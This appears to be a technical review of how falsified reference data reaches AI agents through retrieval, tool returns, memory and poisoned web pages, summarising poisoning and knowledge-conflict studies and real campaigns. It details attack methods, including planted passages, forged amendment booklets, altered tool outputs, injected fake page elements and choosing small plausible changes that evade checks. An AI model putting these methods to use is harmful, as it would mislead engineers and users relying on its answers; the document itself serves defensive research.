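# Defending AI agents against plausible but falsified technical reference data

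## What falsified reference data is and how it reaches an agent

Falsified reference data is a figure, unit, tolerance, operating condition or procedure step that someone has deliberately made wrong in a source that an AI agent consults, without adding any instruction to the agent. An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (a neural network trained to continue text) works towards a goal over several steps, such as searching, opening files, running calculations and acting on the results. Much of the work people give agents depends on values the agents look up, and a wrong value can cause harm even if no one has attacked the model itself.

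Suppose an engineer asks an agent to size an aluminium bracket. The agent finds a datasheet for the alloy 6061-T6, but somebody has changed the listed yield strength (the stress at which the metal starts to deform permanently) from 276 to 300 megapascals (MPa). The engineer wants a safety factor of 1.5, so the agent divides 300 by 1.5 and allows a stress of 200 MPa. The metal still yields at 276 MPa, so the true safety factor is 276/200, or 1.38. With the correct figure, the agent would have allowed 184 MPa and made the bracket a little thicker. The agent's arithmetic is correct, and nothing on the sheet looks odd. A yield strength of 300 MPa is ordinary for an aluminium alloy and is below the tensile strength of about 310 MPa that datasheets usually list for 6061-T6.

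### How outside text enters a model's context

A language model computes its output from its parameters, which are the numbers set during training, and its context, which is the text the surrounding program supplies at that moment. Parametric knowledge is what the model learned in training and can state without looking anything up. The context consists of the operator's instructions, the user's question, and any documents or results the program has added.

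Agents look things up because a model's parametric knowledge ends with its training data and is limited on obscure subjects. The yield strength of 6061-T6 aluminum probably appears many times in that data, but the temperature limits of a relay that went on sale last month are unlikely to appear at all.

They do this in two main ways. The first is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which a search component picks passages from a collection and adds them to the question. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes the mechanism. Encoders f and g turn the question Q and each text T in the collection, respectively, into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The retriever computes a similarity score, Sim(f(Q), g(T)), for each text and passes the k highest-scoring texts to the model. The score measures whether a passage is about the question, not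 whether it is true. A datasheet in which 300 has replaced 276 keeps almost all its wording, so it should rank about where the genuine sheet did.

The second way is a tool call. The model writes a request, such as a database query, the program runs it, and the result, called the tool return, goes into the context. Tool returns can come from a search engine, a database, a script or another agent. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, describe a case where an agent calls a tool f with input x and should receive f(x), but something between the tool and the agent substitutes an altered result. They call the alteration silent when the result keeps the expected format, reports success and remains relevant enough to support a plausible answer.

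### Why a detector of commands misses it

Most security work on agents concerns prompt injection, in which an agent obeys text placed in its input as if it were an instruction. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) places prompt injection in a wider scheme that classifies attacks by where they appear and how they work. An attack is direct if it comes in the user's own message and indirect if it sits in a document that the agent retrieves. Either kind can work through an instruction or through data, meaning claims that the model comes to accept.

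| | Direct: in the user's message | Indirect: in a retrieved document |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A user orders the model to play a character who has no rules | A recipe page contains an order to send bitcoin to a wallet |
| Data | A user wraps a request for a napalm recipe in a story about a grandmother | A page promises lifetime free flights in return for bitcoin |

Schlichtkrull calls the bottom right-hand case an attack by content. Two airline advertisements, both offering tickets for £100, show how it differs from injection. One adds an instruction to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper, and a filter can learn to spot such instructions. The other adds a promise to refund 90% of the price after three days. This offer is a fraud only if the seller doesn't pay the refund, and no analysis of the sentence can reveal that because the wording is the same either way.

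The same goes for "yield strength: 300 MPa", which is false on a sheet for 6061-T6 but could be true on one for another alloy. Training the detector better does not help, because there is no command for it to find. Stricter settings could even do harm, because technical procedures consist largely of commands, and a filter that flagged every imperative would flag every maintenance manual. People also do poorly when judging from wording alone. Schlichtkrull cites research in which human experts trying to recognise deception performed at or below chance.

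Schlichtkrull proposes automated fact-checking as a remedy for all attacks by content, which include slanted reviews, omissions, bad arguments and scams. Falsified reference data is a narrow category of these attacks. It is easier to check in one respect, because a yield strength has a right answer that somebody can measure. But a datasheet lacks the warning signs that a careful reader would notice in a scam, such as an urgent tone or an offer that is too generous.

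### Where the boundaries run

Honest errors also produce wrong figures, and a bracket built from one is just as weak. Intent matters to the defence because a falsifier can choose a value with the checks in mind. A typing error is random and may turn 276 into 726 or 27.6, which a crude range check catches. A false claim copied in good faith is harder to classify. In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania and described it in two blog posts and two preprints. Chatbots repeated it, and so did some scientists, who cited the preprints, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Those scientists made an honest error, but an agent that reads only their papers still picks up a deliberately false claim. It makes sense to classify such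 a claim by its origin and count it as falsified, though the agent may be unable to see that origin.

Falsified data can reach an agent as a forged update, which makes the genuine figure seem out of date. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) describes attacks on a question-answering system built on the UK's Approved Documents, the official guidance on building regulations. In this field, amendments do replace figures, and several official editions of one provision can coexist. One attack used a fabricated "amendment booklet", which an agent that sensibly prefers the newest edition will favour over the genuine document. In that test, all 18 of the system's answers repeated the fabricated notices, though often they still gave the right value. A falsifier can also put a current date on a superseded edition,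 so that figures that were once correct seem to be still in force.

Satire is deliberately false but not meant to fool anyone. Schlichtkrull distinguishes it from disinformation, which is meant to fool, and from "botbait", which is disinformation written for AI agents. The same text can be both satire and botbait. In June 2026, members of a Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI systems with false material posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies after the vice president bit him. Hardly any human reader would believe this, but for a time DuckDuckGo's AI search summary stated that Trump was dead. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that Reddit took no action because it regards the group as "clearly satire". One of the bixonimania preprints stated that the whole paper was made up. The test for an agent has to be whether it would act on the claim, because the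 consequences are the same whether or not the author was joking.

Falsified data is hard to separate from prompt injection when an attacker forges data that the agent's own software normally produces. Web agents often work from a summary of the page that gives every button an identifier. The software numbers the elements in order, so an attacker can predict the next identifier. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes a product review containing a line that imitates an entry in this summary. The model mistook the line for a "Read More" button and tried to click it. The paper confirmed the weakness in three real agents, including Claude in Chrome. The review contained false data and no command, but the attack works more like prompt injection because the forged line misleads only the software, whereas a false yield strength would also mislead a human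 engineer.

### What a falsifier can change

An attacker can often falsify data more effectively by changing what a number means than by changing its digits. Tao and Yin give the example of an agent that asks which store had the highest revenue. The correct answer is Store B, with $450,000, but the altered tool return attributes that amount to Store A. A test of whether $450,000 is a reasonable revenue passes because the amount is genuine. Their benchmark also includes changed units, wrong denominators, exchanged column meanings and stale descriptions of the data. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) notes in its list of poisoning methods that replacing a name or number in place also helps the attacker because it leaves no added text.

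Five kinds of check might detect a change. The model can compare the value with its parametric knowledge. A consistency check tests whether figures linked by a definition or law agree. A plausibility check tests whether a value or procedure is physically possible or lies in the usual range, if necessary by measurement. Corroboration is support from a second source not derived from the first. Provenance is the record of where a value came from and who could have changed it. The table gives an example of each kind of falsification and the check it most threatens.

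| What changes | Example | Which check it threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Number | A yield strength of 276 MPa becomes 300 MPa | Plausibility, if the change is small; consistency, if no other figure on the sheet depends on it |
| Unit | A torque of 25 N·m becomes 25 lb·ft, about 36% more | Any comparison of sources that matches the digits and skips the unit |
| Tolerance | A shaft of 20 mm ± 0.01 mm becomes 20 mm ± 0.1 mm | Measurement of a sample, because a good shaft lies within both limits |
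| Operating condition | A current rating for 25 °C appears as a rating for 85 °C | Parametric knowledge and corroboration, because the number itself is genuine and turns up elsewhere |
| Item | The 276 MPa of 6061-T6 appears in the row for 6061-T4, which yields at about 145 MPa | Plausibility, because the value belongs to a close relative |
| Step or order | "Discharge the capacitors" moves from before to after "open the cover" | Consistency and range checks on figures, because no figure has changed |

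The right-hand column omits provenance because its usefulness does not depend on what was changed. A provenance record that shows unauthorised edits exposes all six kinds of falsification, but a falsifier who is authorised to edit can make any of them undetected.

A falsifier can also choose which way to change a value. Loosening a requirement endangers people, while tightening it wastes material and money and may look like caution. The building test used a loosened and a tightened version of the values, and neither direction worked more often on the system. In the pairs where only one version worked, it was the loosened one ten times and the tightened one ten times.

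### What the falsifier controls, and the routes in

*PoisonedRAG*, which first circulated in 2024, made retrieval poisoning a research subject in its own right, and later work has largely kept its assumptions about the attacker. The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, then adds a few texts to the collection that the system searches. The attacker cannot see the rest of the collection and cannot see, change or query the model. Each planted text must rank among the k texts that the retriever selects, and it must lead the model to the wrong answer when it is the only context. Zou and colleagues reached success rates of about 90% with five planted texts per question in collections of millions of texts. They tested general questions, such as who runs a company, on models that are now old, so the figure is a poor guide to how a current agent treats a datasheet.

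The assumptions for falsified reference data are similar. The falsifier can alter or add content in at least one source and knows the subject well enough to pick a believable value. The falsifier cannot alter the model's parameters, the operator's instructions, the user's question or the agent's calculator. At least some other sources or instruments are also beyond the falsifier's control. This last assumption is necessary because an agent whose sources and measurements are all false has nothing to check them against.

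It makes a large difference whether the falsifier adds a text or edits an existing one, because an added text leaves the true value in the collection, where it competes with the false one, while an edit removes it. Tao and Yin deliberately leave the source tables intact and corrupt only what the tool returns, so their agents can always go back to the original rows. The agent with the bracket can't check the original value if it has only one sheet.

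There are four main routes.

Public web pages are the most open route to an agent. An attacker can set up a site, edit a wiki or break into a reputable site. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents.

An insider can upload falsified documents to a shared document store, such as a company's library of standards and drawings, even though such a store seems safer. Collections of regulations come from many sources and grow by amendment, so a document of uncertain origin does not stand out in them.

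A false value lasts longer once it enters an agent's memory, the notes that the agent keeps from one task to the next. Schlichtkrull compares this route to advertising, which plants a memory that influences a later choice. If the agent has noted "6061-T6: 300 MPa", the note remains after someone corrects the sheet it came from, and quite possibly doesn't mention that sheet.

Anyone who controls a database, server or other agent that an AI agent relies on can falsify the data a tool returns to it, even if the underlying source is accurate.

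Falsified reference data can be quick to produce. In the experiments with AI security agents in *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026), each poisoned write-up took 30 to 60 minutes to produce. Invented but specific numbers made the write-ups more convincing, and the most successful ones made claims the agent could not easily test, about external software or how a program behaves when it runs. Where little other evidence existed, one plausible text was enough to mislead the agent. Technical reference data is often similarly hard to test and hard to check against other sources. Many parts have exactly one datasheet, and an agent without a test bench cannot measure the load at which a bracket yields.

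### Documented campaigns

In China, companies sell the service of feeding false facts to chatbots. For a consumer-rights programme in March 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV had an industry insider invent a smartwatch, the Apollo-9, with "quantum entanglement sensing" and a battery life on the level of a black hole. The insider used software bought openly online. According to the China Media Project (2026), a popular chatbot was recommending the watch within hours, and several platforms were recommending it three days later. Caixin Global (2026) reports that just over ten fake articles were behind the recommendations. Three-month subscriptions to such services cost between 3,600 and 32,800 yuan, and one provider told CCTV it had more than 200 clients in a year. The staged demonstration is good evidence that false product data can easily reach chatbots, but we can infer little from its absurd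 specifications about whether a chatbot would notice a subtle change.

An attacker may need even fewer than ten articles. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier relays a journalist's account of spending 20 minutes on one web page about an invented hot-dog-eating championship. Leading chatbots were repeating the false story in less than a day.

Political campaigns work on a larger scale. Before the US elections of November 2026, the security firm VisionHeight found networks of fake local news sites in at least 14 states. Their text was written for AI crawlers (the programs that collect web pages for AI companies) and was hardly readable for people. CyberScoop's *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the sites cite one another, and that the AI search engine Perplexity listed one of them as the first source for an answer. Such circular citation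 would also mislead an agent that checks technical data merely by counting agreeing sources.

False telephone numbers come closest in form to falsified reference data. An agent looks up a support number and passes it on. A false number has the right format, and no physical law makes one number more likely than another. In December 2025, the security company Aurascape described how attackers spread fake airline support numbers across the web, including on compromised government and university sites, so that AI assistants would present them as official. The attackers did not use prompt injection. Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* found similar numbers in PDF "support guides" on 14 sites that had probably been hacked. In September 2026, the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il reported another campaign to plant false contact details in AI platforms.

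The closest real-world example of technical falsification is Poison Fountain, a protest project that, according to Red Hot Cyber, serves AI crawlers pages of code with hard-to-spot logic errors. However, it targets the training of future models rather than lookups by current agents.

None of these campaigns planted false material properties, ratings or procedures for agents to look up, and no such case appears to be on public record. This is only mildly reassuring, because someone who calls a false support number may soon find out, but a bracket with a safety factor of 1.38 usually holds, so false data behind its design could go unnoticed.

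The closest evidence is therefore He's laboratory test with building guidance, which had 150 questions about provisions such as the width of an escape stair or the height of a guard rail. With five planted passages per question, the system gave the attacker's value in 33 cases, or 22%, counting only answers that omitted the correct value and were not refusals. The test covered one system with one model, and the rate is far below the 90% reported in *PoisonedRAG*, although the two studies differ in material and scoring. The answers were almost as assertive under poisoning, even though they were less accurate. The share of strongly assertive answers fell by only 4.3 percentage points, while accuracy among the questions that the system answered fell by 21.6.

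## When a document contradicts what the model has learned

A model that has learned that the yield strength of 6061-T6 is 276 MPa could compare that figure with a datasheet that lists 300 MPa. The disagreement could warn the model that the datasheet may be wrong, without a second source or an instrument. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict and have measured how models respond to it since at least 2021, though mostly because they had the opposite worry, that a model would ignore a current document and repeat outdated information.

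*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) divides conflicts into the usual three kinds. In a context-memory conflict, a document contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. In an inter-context conflict, two documents contradict each other. In an intra-memory conflict, the model's own knowledge is inconsistent, so it gives different answers when someone rephrases the question.

The alarm relies on conflicts between context and memory, but genuine documents often cause such conflicts too. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, collected up to ten Google results for each of about 1,500 unambiguous questions, and human annotators found conflicting answers for about 25% of the questions. A model trained on such pages can easily learn several values for one quantity. For 6061-T6, handbooks usually list 276 MPa as the typical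 yield strength, while standards set a minimum of about 240 MPa. These two figures differ by about 36 MPa, whereas the false value of 300 MPa is only 24 MPa above the typical one.

### From clinging to memory to following the page

The early results looked promising for an alarm. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions with a passage that answered them and replaced every mention of the answer with another of the same type, such as a different person, place or number. One altered passage stated that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, and the model still answered "Germany". They kept only questions that the model got right with the original passage, and measured a memorisation ratio:

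M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of cases in which the model gave the original answer, and p_s the share in which it gave the substitute. Models trained on general search questions went back to the original answer up to 20% of the time, and models trained on news questions up to 75%. The ratio rose as model size increased from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. Longpre and colleagues considered this reliance on memory a fault and trained the models on altered passages, after which they hardly ever showed it. That training makes sense if the documents are sound, but it also removes a warning that a document may be false.

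Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the swaps were simply clumsy. If London replaces Washington in a sentence that also mentions the Washington Monument, the monument still points to the old answer. The team instead had ChatGPT write a fluent new passage supporting the false answer. With two such passages as the only evidence, ChatGPT's memorisation ratio was 3.7% and GPT-4's was 8.9%. When the models saw one passage supporting each answer, the ratios rose to 43% and 65%.

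A datasheet with one edited number is technically a swap, but it isn't clumsy. Unless another figure depends on that number, nothing else on the sheet points to 276 the way the monument points to Washington. The results with fluent passages are therefore the better guide to how a model would treat the datasheet.

### ClashEval: how far off, and how sure

Unlike those two studies, *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) varied the size of the error, which matters most for technical data. Its 1,294 questions cover drug dosages, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places. The 249 dosage questions are based on UpToDate, a reference site for clinicians.

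In the test, the model first answers a question q with no document, which gives its prior answer, r(q). It then answers again with a document c in its context, which gives r(q|c). The document is either genuine or altered. To alter documents about dosages, records and news, Wu and colleagues multiplied the true value by 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3, 5 or 10. They moved dates by up to a century and replaced names with variants that ranged from slight to comical.

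They define context bias as the probability of a wrong final answer when the model's prior answer was right and the document was wrong. Prior bias is the same probability when the document was right and the prior answer was wrong. The table shows what the models chose in each situation. Its second column gives the override rate, the share of false values that a model adopts on questions it can answer correctly by itself.

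| Model | Document false: adopted the false value | Document false: kept its own correct answer | Document true: kept its own wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 5.7% |

In the remaining cases the models gave a third answer. The paper's summary scores for the two biases (30.4% for GPT-4o, for instance) are half the figures in the table, apparently because the denominator includes equal numbers of cases from both situations. General ability was a poor guide to resistance to false values. GPT-4o led a popular general ranking of chatbots at the time, yet it adopted false values about twice as often as Claude Opus.

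In the results, the further a false value lies from the truth, the less often the models adopt it. One question asks for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults, which the reference gives as 30 mg. GPT-4o's prior answer was 20 mg, a third too low. The model still kept that answer when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, the last of which is ten times the limit. When the document gave 45 mg, one and a half times the limit, the model answered 45.

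Models also followed the document more often when their prior answer was less probable. A model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces, and the average over the answer is a rough measure of the model's confidence. The slopes ranged from −0.1 to −0.45, depending on the model and the field. At the steepest slope, a prior answer that is 10 percentage points more probable makes the model 4.5 points less likely to follow the document. Even going from no confidence to complete confidence would lower the rate by only 45 points.

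A falsifier who knows this will make a small change to an obscure item. The defender can adjust the prompt. GPT-4 followed documents less when the prompt invited it to use its own judgement than when it demanded strict adherence. Adding four related documents also helped, cutting GPT-4o's override rate from 58.2% to 38.3% in a separate run. But the extra documents made Claude Opus less likely to adopt the true value from a correct document, with the rate falling from 90.1% to 77.8%.

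### Choosing the answer by its probability

Wu and colleagues used the link with confidence to correct the model's choice of answer. Their program runs the question with and without the document, computes the mean token probability of each answer, and keeps the more probable one. A refined version compares percentiles instead of raw probabilities, because the distribution is heavily skewed for answers given with a document and nearly flat for answers given without one. The percentile measures how confident an answer is relative to others of the same kind.

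A second run of the model and some arithmetic produced large gains for GPT-4o. The simple version raised accuracy from 61.5% to 69.3%, and the refined version raised it to 75.4%. Context bias, on the halved scale, fell from 30.4% to 10.7%.

However, the method needs token probabilities, which many commercial models do not supply. Wu and colleagues could apply it to only three of their six models. Calculating the percentiles also requires a set of earlier answers for comparison. The method suits a short answer to a single question much better than an agent's work, where a yield strength might enter a calculation at step four and never appear in the final text. An agent would have to isolate each value it looked up and prompt the model for that value separately.

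A model's probabilities can overstate its accuracy. On drug dosages, GPT-4o's prior answers had a mean probability of 81.8%, but only 57.8% of them were right. Longpre and colleagues had already found that conflict tends to lower a model's confidence. Their models were more confident with the original passage than with the altered one in 64% to 74% of cases, depending on the data. But that comparison requires the original passage, and a defender who had it could detect the change without measuring confidence.

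### How the task changes the outcome

An agent's instructions affect how it handles these conflicts as much as the evidence does. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first established what each model believed by checking that it gave the same answer across several phrasings. They then used the same conflicts in five tasks: copying a sentence from the passage, answering only from the passage, answering only from the model's own knowledge, reporting both views, and answering from two passages that disagree.

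The experiments also varied how plausible the contradiction was. If a model has learned that boulders from an asteroid impact carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, then a passage that attributes the grooves to Mars's gravity is a plausible contradiction, while one that attributes them to a dance party is implausible.

When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to rely on its own knowledge, it repeated its earlier answer 89.2% of the time if a passage agreed with that answer, 71.8% if the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% if the contradiction was plausible. Some of these changes may be reasonable, because the questions came from collections in which more than one answer is defensible, and a good passage might reasonably lead the model to change its answer. The result is still discouraging for defenders, since falsified reference data is designed to be plausible.

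In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tries to explain the field's contradictory results by arguing that experimenters have been studying three different situations. If a model sees only one document, its response depends on the document's quality. If the model can also choose its own answer, its response depends on how well it knows the fact. If the task specifies which source to use, that instruction outweighs everything else.

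The experiments used 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, each paired with a one-sentence false statement, such as a wrong director. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer. The last column covers 100 of the questions, asked with a prompt that warned the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge.

| Model | False statement alone | After the model had given its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
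|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

These figures include questions that the models could not answer unaided, so they are not override rates. Jeripity Venkata also reports a version in which the prompt merely reminded the model of its earlier answer. When that answer had been right, GPT-5.5 still adopted the false statement in 98.2% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 93.2%.

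The reconciliation is only partly convincing. The claim that document quality explains the gap between Longpre's and Xie's results relies on comparing their papers, since the new experiments did not vary quality. The two teams also tested very different models. The effect of instructions is much better supported, although GPT-5.2's 33.7% seems inconsistent with GPT-5.5's near-perfect resistance. This is probably because Sun and colleagues used full passages on contestable questions, while Jeripity Venkata used a bare sentence and an explicit warning. A datasheet is more like a full passage than a bare sentence.

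Telling an agent to ignore the document is a strange defence when its job is to look things up. A more practical idea is to have the agent write down the value it expects before it opens the document. Committing to an answer in an earlier turn helped GPT-5.5 somewhat, but mainly for famous facts. It adopted the false answer for 94.6% of the most obscure subjects and 71.0% of the best known.

### Whether newer models resist better

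These results give no sign that the problem is going away as models improve. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 deferred to a lone false sentence more often than GPT-4o and Claude Opus deferred to ClashEval's altered documents, though the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 now have successors, which may not behave the same way.

Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 open models with prompts that stated a false capital, author or founder and then asked for the true one. Larger models relied more on memory. Further training after the initial phase had no consistent effect. On average, it made Qwen3 models rely on memory 12.7 points less and the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models 20.9 points more. A fluent passage supporting the false statement made all 31 models more likely to follow it.

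Wording mattered more than any of this. In Qwen3-14B, switching from a question-and-answer format to a sentence beginning "Of course" changed how often the model answered from memory by up to 95 percentage points. An operator who sees an agent reject false values with one phrasing therefore learns little about how it will behave with another.

### Reading the conflict inside the model

A model may register a conflict internally and follow the document anyway. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, looked for such a signal in Llama3-8B, a small open model with 32 layers. They recorded its activations, the numbers that each layer passes on, at the last position before the answer begins. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes

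P(conflict) = σ(xW)

where x is the list of activations, W a list of learned weights, and σ a function that squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. In the earliest layers the probe did no better than chance. Its accuracy began to rise around layer 8 and peaked at about 90% around layer 14. A different probe, which predicted whether the model would side with memory or document, reached its best accuracy a little later, around layer 16. In principle, a monitor could catch the conflict before the model has produced a single word of its answer.

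Two papers from 2026 report similar signals. *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Laraspata, Castellano and Vessio) repeated the experiment and got about 80%. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* tested linear probes on models that handle images as well as text, and the probes scored between 93% and 99% on a measure where chance is 50%.

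Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, went further and changed the model's choice. They averaged the activations for plain questions, subtracted the average for the same questions with a contradicting passage, and called the difference v. During an answer they replaced the activation h at one layer with

h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards its memory, and a negative α pushes it towards the document. On one set of altered passages, a positive α raised the share of remembered answers from 33.7% to 56.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 32.8% to 80.9% in Gemma-2-9B.

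Steering of this kind is unsuitable as a defence by itself because it turns the model away from true documents as well as false ones. A probe that only raises a flag is more useful. But both techniques need access to activations, which customers of the large commercial models do not have, and most of this work tested small open models on swapped names, such as Taiwan for Germany. It is not known whether changing 276 to 300 leaves any trace in the activations. *NumPert* (2025) notes that even in research on automated fact-checking, most studies do not test numerical reasoning on long, realistic evidence.

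### What the model would have to know

Using a model's memory to flag false values in a document works only if the model knows the true value, recalls it precisely enough, and has reason to trust it over the document. Each condition holds for some lookups but fails for many of the lookups that agents do most often.

A model can notice that a document contradicts what it has learned only if it has learned the relevant fact. Without the document, GPT-4o correctly answered only 57.8% of ClashEval's drug questions, which concern medicines in a standard clinical reference, and 8.8% of its news questions. Newer models have learned more, but not the ratings of parts released after their training or the tolerances in a company's private drawings. For those values, the model has nothing to compare with the document, so it can't detect a false one this way. Worse, it may produce a confident guess that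 is then mistaken for something it learned.

Precision is the harder problem because it affects well-known values too. The smallest change in ClashEval was 20%. The change from 276 to 300 MPa is under 9%, and the trend in the results suggests that models would accept it even more readily. A more sensitive check would not solve this. If the model flagged any value more than 10% away from the 276 MPa it remembers, it would still accept the false 300 MPa and would reject the genuine minimum of 240 MPa. Memory can even make a falsification more convincing when someone has moved a genuine figure to the wrong operating condition, because the model may well recognise the number.

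That leaves the question of which source to believe. Let p be the probability that the model's memory is right and q the probability that the document is right. If their errors are independent, and exactly one of them is right, the chance that it is the memory is

p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

This probability is above one half only when p is greater than q. With GPT-4o's 57.8% on dosages and a reference site that is right 99% of the time, it is about 1.4%, so a model that sided with its memory would be wrong in nearly 99 disagreements out of 100. If half of all documents were false, the probability would rise to 58%. ClashEval is closer to this second case because it contains many more altered documents than genuine ones, and Wu and colleagues say that it has an enriched rate of errors. Deference to documents is therefore mostly sensible in ordinary use, even though it looks bad in the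 benchmark.

A model should trust its memory over a document only where that memory is extremely reliable, as it may be for the density of water or the melting point of aluminium. But Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that manipulated text changed models' answers more easily on facts that never change than on facts that change regularly. The reverse would be better for reference data, since a product rating might need updating and a physical constant does not.

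### When the document is right

An agent that distrusts documents will also reject genuine corrections, which are far more common than forgeries. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) measured how often models without any special defence reject such corrections. They gave models real documents containing the right answers to questions the models had answered wrongly from memory. Across six question sets, Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B kept their wrong answers in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases.

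Defences increase prior bias. Under the refined probability correction in ClashEval, it rose from 2.1% to 8.5% for GPT-4o and from 2.1% to 18.8% for Llama-3. These scores are on the halved scale, and doubling them implies that the corrected Llama-3 answered wrongly in more than a third of the cases where the document corrected an error in its memory.

Instructions to trust the document don't fully prevent the error either. When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to answer only from the passage, it scored about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted what it had learned than when the passage agreed with it. A second model used as a checker can make the same error. When GPT-4o was told to grade answers against a passage, it marked some wrong because they clashed with its own knowledge, even though they matched the passage.

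Kortukov and colleagues found that a model is more likely to keep an outdated value when that value also appears in the document. If a manufacturer lowers a relay's temperature limit from 85 °C to 70 °C after failures in the field, the revision notice will probably print both figures, and an agent that uses the old one will run the relay too hot.

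## How agents treat false search and tool results

Most of the experiments on knowledge conflict gave a model a false passage and asked for an immediate answer. The models in ClashEval, for example, could not consult another source. An agent can search again, open another page or redo a calculation, which gives it more chances to catch a false value. Whether it does depends on whether it makes these checks and on what they return.

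### Three tools with altered results

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with three tools: web search, a sub-agent (a second language model that reads a document and reports back) and a code executor that runs programs the agent writes.

The web search test used 418 factual questions. The agents wrote their own queries, and a language model rewrote the results to support a fixed wrong answer. A plausible wrong answer was a real value that had once been correct or was easy to confuse with the right one, such as Olaf Scholz for the current German chancellor. Other versions used the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11", or an invented name, such as Teslan Fengrave. The rewriting also removed the true answer, so an agent that searched again would mostly find the same false one and had only its parametric knowledge to contradict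 it.

The sub-agent summarised papers and novels in five sentences each, and the main agent never saw the originals. In the altered summaries, a false claim replaced a central true one. For example, the summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, described the Transformer as relying on convolution instead of attention.

The code executor worked on 300 arithmetic problems. Yang and colleagues replaced each number o in its output with

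o′ = s × o × r or o′ = s × o ÷ r, where r = 1 + p/100

Here s is +1 or −1, and p sets the size of the error. For plausible errors, p was drawn between 1 and 100, and for large ones, between 101 and 10,000. With s = +1, a p of 8.7 would turn 276 into 300. The factor stayed the same throughout a problem, so running the same code again gave the same wrong number.

The table shows the averages for plausible changes.

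| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

A high adoption rate is not necessarily a fault, because an agent that doesn't know the answer has good reason to believe its search results. The override rate is more worrying because it covers only questions that the model had answered correctly in at least two of three attempts without the tool. In more than half of those cases, a false search result replaced the right answer.

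The agents filtered out some nonsense. They adopted unrelated answers such as "11" in 12.6% of cases, and made-up names or absurd numbers in 36.9%. They seem to accept an answer more easily if it is of the right type, even if nothing by that name exists.

How well a model resisted false results from one tool did not reliably predict how well it resisted them from another. Muse Glimmer, an open model, had an override rate of 4.7% with the code executor and 59.1% with web search. Gemini 3.7 Flash did comparatively well with both, at 7.1% and 21.3%, while GPT-5.4-nano had rates of 60.2% and 76.4%.

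In web search, the agents abandoned correct answers about permanent facts almost as often as those about fast-changing ones, with override rates of 53.9% and 56.1%. All 14 models initially named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey that flew on an earlier rocket without reaching orbit.

### The size and sign of a numerical error

The 35.5% adoption rate for the code executor understates the danger from a careful falsifier, who would have no reason to make a value such as yield strength negative. Half of the altered results had the wrong sign, and agents adopted 14.7% of those plausible errors, compared with 56.3% of the ones that kept the correct sign.

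Agents adopted large errors only slightly less often than smaller ones. When the result was between about 2 and 101 times too large or too small, they adopted it in 24.5% of cases. The two ranges are too broad to show whether adoption rates differ between an error of 5% and one of 50%.

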